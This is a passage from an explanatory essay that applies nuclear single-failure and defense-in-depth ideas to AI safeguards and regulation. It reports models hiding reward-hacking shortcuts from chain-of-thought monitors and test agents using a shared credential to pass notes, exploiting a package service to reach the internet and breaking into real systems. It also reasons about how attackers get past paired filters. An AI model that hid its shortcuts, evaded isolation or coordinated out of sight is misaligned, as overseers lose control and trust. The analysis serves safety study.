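*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's safety report. The run was small and was not used in any model Google released. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, those words stayed about as common as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

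This could make a monitor miss more shortcuts while raising fewer alerts. Suppose the monitor catches all the shortcuts the model mentions, and only those, and that the number of shortcuts rises in proportion to the signs of them. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the monitor would catch 89 and miss 11. By the end there would be 126, and it would catch 80 and miss 46. Anyone who looked only at the alerts would think the model had improved slightly, although it was taking more shortcuts and leaving about four times as many unmentioned.

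Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its grading system in about 8% of training episodes. The same technical error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so one mistake may have weakened the same safeguard in three models.

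Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught the error. With 8% of episodes affected, 100 samples have a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected episode. The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding an earlier error at Anthropic, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000. The practical harm may have been modest, since Anthropic did not rely much on reading its models' reasoning when it assessed their risks. One of Redwood's researchers also doubts that these accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do.

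A training measure unrelated to a monitor can also weaken it. Developers sometimes add a penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version as it learns. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with this penalty still learned to take shortcuts, but their reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. Models trained without it showed more misbehavior of other kinds. A developer who tested only for those kinds would conclude that the penalty made the model safer, and might never check how it affected the monitor.

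### Barriers that fell together in agent tests

In the summer of 2026, several organizations disclosed that AI agents had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the testers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do. Like a reactor running with one safety train out for repair, these tests had fewer barriers left, so it mattered more whether those barriers were independent.

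At OpenAI, two of the remaining barriers depended on one piece of software. Each agent ran in its own closed environment, which was supposed to separate it from the internet and from other agents. But the agents needed software packages, which they got from a single internal service, often with the same login credential. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents used that credential to leave notes for one another on the service. They also found flaws in the service that let them reach the internet. The network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, but they did not block the route through the service.

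A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. After a second alert on July 5, staff took the service offline, blocked the known flaws and stopped giving new runs the shared credential. Tests resumed on July 7. The next day, agents began reaching the internet through a different flaw in the service, and they found another way to leave notes. OpenAI did not detect the new activity until July 19. Even after the fixes, internet isolation and separation between agents still depended on the same service.

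Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 test runs, six of which led to unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Because of a misunderstanding, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, when the test environment, supplied by an outside company, was connected to the internet. The misunderstanding removed the network barrier and also weakened the model's own restraint, because the model took real systems for part of the exercise. The nuclear definition would count the loss of both safeguards as a single failure, since they had the same cause.

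The newest of the three models stopped when it realized that its target was real, while the oldest realized this in all four of its runs and carried on. Anthropic warns against reading much into so few cases, but the cases suggest that a model's training can sometimes provide protection even when its instructions are false.

According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access and turned off the cyber filters, and did not tell the models to avoid the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says Claude Mythos 5 then took a series of unauthorized actions online. Because the testers had removed two barriers themselves, the case is weak evidence about whether barriers fail independently.

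OpenAI and Anthropic both maintain that the safeguards on their public products would have detected or blocked what their agents did. That is plausible, but the safeguards were off during these tests, so the tests could not confirm it. The incidents are therefore better evidence about how companies isolate test systems than about their public products.

These incidents show that safeguards can share weaknesses other than blind spots common to two models. Outside experts blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). The causes were a shared service, a shared credential and a misunderstanding between two companies. Buying a filter from a different developer would not have removed any of them. Similarly, staff actions and faulty procedures have disabled whole groups of emergency diesel generators more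 often than design errors have.

### When an attacker looks for the overlap

All the figures for joint failure so far are based on chance failures, but an attacker can keep trying until something works. In the opening example, someone who sends varied dangerous requests would need about 400 attempts on average to get past two independent filters, and about 40 if the filters share half their misses. The attacker can then reuse the method that worked, and its success rate may stay close to 100% until the company notices, so the average miss rate from a test is a poor guide to how often the filters will fail during that time.

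Even independent filters lose some of their value if the attacker can tell which one blocked a request. The attacker may then be able to work on each filter separately and combine what they learned, which could take about 20 attempts per filter, or 40 in total, instead of 400. The model itself might also be the attacker. Redwood Research argues that systems for controlling such models are roughly as strong as their weakest point, so a capable model might exploit even a small amount of unmonitored activity.

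Security engineers design a defense against an attacker with defined abilities instead of estimating how often it fails by chance. Reactor security rules do this with the design basis threat. Average miss rates then matter less than whether testers with those abilities can find one method that defeats two safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) takes a step in this direction by setting out threat models for each type of harm and evaluating how severe successful jailbreaks are.

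Defenders can also detect an attacker from failed attempts, an advantage that reactor operators lack. Suppose the company closes an account after 20 blocked requests. An attacker with one account then has about a 5% chance of getting past two independent filters, and about a 40% chance if the filters share half their misses. Independence therefore still helps against a determined attacker, provided the company can limit the number of attempts.

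The reply seems right, but it depends on describing the attacker accurately. At OpenAI, agents in separate test runs shared credentials and methods through the notes they left. A threat definition based on one agent working alone would have been too weak, even if every safeguard had passed a test against it.

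## Do today's AI rules and company policies ask for anything similar?

None of the main rules for advanced AI in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois requires a developer to show that its system stays safe after losing any one safeguard. They mostly require developers to write their own plans for managing risk, follow them and report on them. The EU's code of practice comes closest to a single-failure test.

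| Question | US reactor rules | EU code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which safeguards earn credit? | Mainly safety-related equipment | Those the developer can justify as robust enough | The developer decides |
| Must the system survive the loss of any one? | Yes, for the main safety functions | No, but the safety margin must allow for failed safeguards | No |
| Must safeguards be independent? | Yes for redundant trains, less strictly for levels of defense | Not mentioned | Not among the required topics |
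| Who checks? | The regulator, before the plant may run | Outside evaluators in most cases, and an EU office that receives a report | State officials receive reports; Illinois adds a yearly outside audit from 2028 |

### The European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

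The code requires developers to choose safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as filters, refusal training or limiting access to vetted users. The more a developer's safety argument depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it. The safety-related label in nuclear licensing follows similar logic, but the code has no special class of credited safeguards and sets no minimum standard of evidence that a safeguard must meet to count.

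Developers also set their own risk limits and must leave a safety margin. The margin must allow for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", but the code doesn't specify how many failures to assume. In the earlier chatbot example, a tenfold margin disappeared when either refusal training or the output filter failed.

The required report to the EU's AI Office might not reveal that a model depends on a single safeguard. It must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities, presumably with few or no safeguards. For the chatbot, the attacker's chance of success would be 0.1% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second. A single-failure test covers the cases in between, where one safeguard has failed and the others still work. The report must also list foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the developer's safety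 argument. If the argument depends on one filter, the developer should arguably say so here, but this provision would not require it to add a second.

The chapter doesn't mention defense in depth or layers, and it calls for independent evaluators but not independent safeguards. It does cover some of the ways safeguards can affect one another. Developers must report the limitations of their safeguards, and the code's example is training that makes bad behavior harder to detect later. The AI Office can also ask for a detailed description of how software components feed into each other. An inspector could use this description to look for one service that supports several barriers, as a nuclear inspector does with circuit drawings.

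The code is much more specific about theft of a model's weights. Developers must plan for outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. This resembles the design basis threat in reactor security. The code also lists protections, such as encrypting stored weights and checking at least every six months who has access to them. Developers may replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective. For misuse, testers must match the abilities of the relevant attackers, but the code doesn't specify those abilities, so developers must determine them.

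Outside evaluators must test the model unless it is similar to one already judged safe, or the developer searches early and can't find anyone qualified. The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release, whereas a reactor owner needs a license before operating the reactor. The office can accept the report up to 15 business days late if the developer sends an interim version.

### Three state laws

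California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train very large models. Each must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including applying safeguards and reviewing, before deployment, whether they are adequate. New York's amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers the same ten subjects but requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle them. Illinois's SB 315 is very similar in substance apart from its audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

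The California and New York laws don't define what makes a safeguard adequate, so a company whose framework relied on one filter would apparently comply if it described that arrangement truthfully and followed it.

The laws do turn a company's own promises into legal duties. In New York, a large developer that doesn't comply with its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If a company wrote a single-failure test into its framework, the state could penalize it for skipping the test. The risk of a penalty would make a voluntary commitment more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

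Illinois adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor reports on whether the developer complied with the law's section on frameworks, assesses its internal controls and recommends improvements. The bill passed the state's House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

It is unclear how deeply auditors will examine the safeguards themselves. Cooley, another law firm, expects AI audits to verify that safeguards work, according to its *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). But the duties that both firms describe center on compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its plan without asking what would happen if the output filter failed.

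State officials may also see only part of the report. DLA Piper notes that developers can redact it to protect trade secrets or security, and that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. NRC reviewers, by comparison, can check an applicant's results with their own calculations.

### What companies promise

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy worked somewhat like a fixed rule. It tied required safeguards to a model's abilities, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic substantially changed the policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls flexibility the new version's fundamental design principle and argues that the change broke promises that people had relied on when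 making important decisions.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, provides for published risk reports and has a section on outside reviewers and the access they get. In the introduction to the first report, Anthropic explains that it weighs the models' abilities against the measures that limit the risk. One appendix is redacted in the public version, so readers of that version cannot check the whole argument.

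Anthropic has also used the language of nuclear safety. An early, explicitly non-binding plan for its stricter protections described a "defense-in-depth strategy" with four main layers: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring of conversations, and jailbreak detection followed by a rapid response (Anthropic). Only the first two are sure to act before a user has the answer. Under the test described earlier, the other two would normally count as a later level of defense, so the plan had fewer spare safeguards than it would if all four layers belonged to the same level.

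The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared company policies with the EU code in November 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2 at the time) called for a report on safeguards, which an internal advisory group would review. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (then version 3.0) called for a safety case before the company released a model with certain dangerous abilities. Both processes could include a single-failure analysis, but the company would judge the result itself.

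### A test with the filters removed

One published assessment shows what such an analysis might find. In January 2025, Anthropic researchers reported tests of Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters that check what a user asks and what the model answers. They sent 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without the filters:

| Safeguards working | Attempts that succeeded |
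|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 86% |
| Refusal training and filters | 4.4% |

The filters stopped about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. They also raised the model's refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed by about 24%.

The first row matters more for a single-failure analysis because it shows the system without either filter, as would happen if both ran on one server and it failed. Training alone stopped only 14% of the attempts. The attempts were designed to defeat training, so the figure is a poor guide to how well training stops ordinary dangerous requests, but a determined attacker would use similar methods. A full analysis would also test the system with each filter removed separately, and with the training removed but both filters kept.

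The two filters and the model may also have the same weaknesses, because Anthropic trained the filters on examples written by its own models. In a public challenge the next month, one participant found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all the challenge's questions. The system would not have met a rule that counted each jailbreak as one failure.

These results are nearly two years old, and newer models and filters may do much better. Still, they show that a developer can measure the effect of losing a layer just by running the same test twice, and can publish the result.

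### AI inside nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators face a related question when a plant owner wants to use AI in the plant. In September 2024, the US, British and Canadian regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets out non-binding principles, which include considering how serious the consequences would be if the AI failed and how much autonomy it has. The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI sorts uses by autonomy into five levels, from no AI to a system that makes decisions without human involvement.

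An AI component in a US reactor's protection system would presumably also have to meet the NRC's policy on digital equipment. Most AI can't be tested on every possible input, since even an image of 100 black-or-white pixels has more than 10³⁰ possible versions. The applicant would therefore probably need a diverse backup, such as a conventional circuit that shuts down the reactor when pressure gets too low.

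The alternative is to show that the plant's risk would hardly change if the software always failed. An AI program that predicts when pump bearings will wear out might easily meet this standard, because staff would still test the pump every few months. A program that decides when to shut down the reactor probably would not, unless other equipment could do the same job. In practice, AI is therefore easiest to introduce for tasks that the safety analysis doesn't rely on.

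AI companies do nearly the opposite when they rely on AI filters to prevent the most severe harms. This is partly excusable, because no conventional program can reliably recognize dangerous biology in ordinary conversation. But the companies also have simpler safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgment, such as identity checks, limits on the number of requests, and a rule that no answer goes out while the filter is down. A nuclear regulator would probably ask how much protection these safeguards provide on their own.

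### Flexibility or a fixed rule?

One argument for flexibility is that the technology is changing quickly. The European Commission's code describes finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge", and encourages developers to find alternatives that work at least as well. A rule that required three safeguards might lead a company to add a third filter with the same flaws as the other two. It might also discourage a better approach, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. Even nuclear regulators are moving toward flexibility. The NRC's 2026 proposal would let applicants justify alternatives to the General Design Criteria.

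The nuclear comparison is of limited help to AI companies. An applicant who departs from the NRC's criteria must still convince the NRC before running the plant, and can often draw on decades of equipment records. AI developers have much shorter records, and the rules described here let them release a model without a regulator's approval of its safeguards. A firm limit would be most useful when a company is under competitive pressure, but the company can respond to that pressure by loosening its own policy.

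Some experts and legislators want firmer requirements. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, concludes that regulation should mandate "multi-layered risk mitigation strategies", along with incident reporting and independent oversight. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% of the experts agreed that outside audits before deployment would be effective. These are expert opinions, which are weaker evidence than test results.

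The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, introduced in May 2026, would require the state's AI office to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028. The office would have to review the standards every year and consider new science, incidents and gaps in the rules. That partly answers the objection that fixed rules go out of date. The bill doesn't specify layers of protection or independence between them, but the office could include a single-failure test in the standards.

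Regulators could reasonably start by requiring developers to report the results of such a test, without setting a pass mark. A developer with four safeguards would repeat its main misuse test four times, with a different safeguard switched off each time, and report how often attackers succeeded. The EU code would need little change, because it already requires reports on safeguards and gives evaluators access to versions of the model with fewer safeguards. The AI Office could keep the details confidential so that they didn't help attackers. Several years of results would help regulators decide what pass mark to set.

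Switching off safeguards one at a time would not reveal every flaw they share, so developers should also test each safeguard alone and report how many attempts get past more than one.
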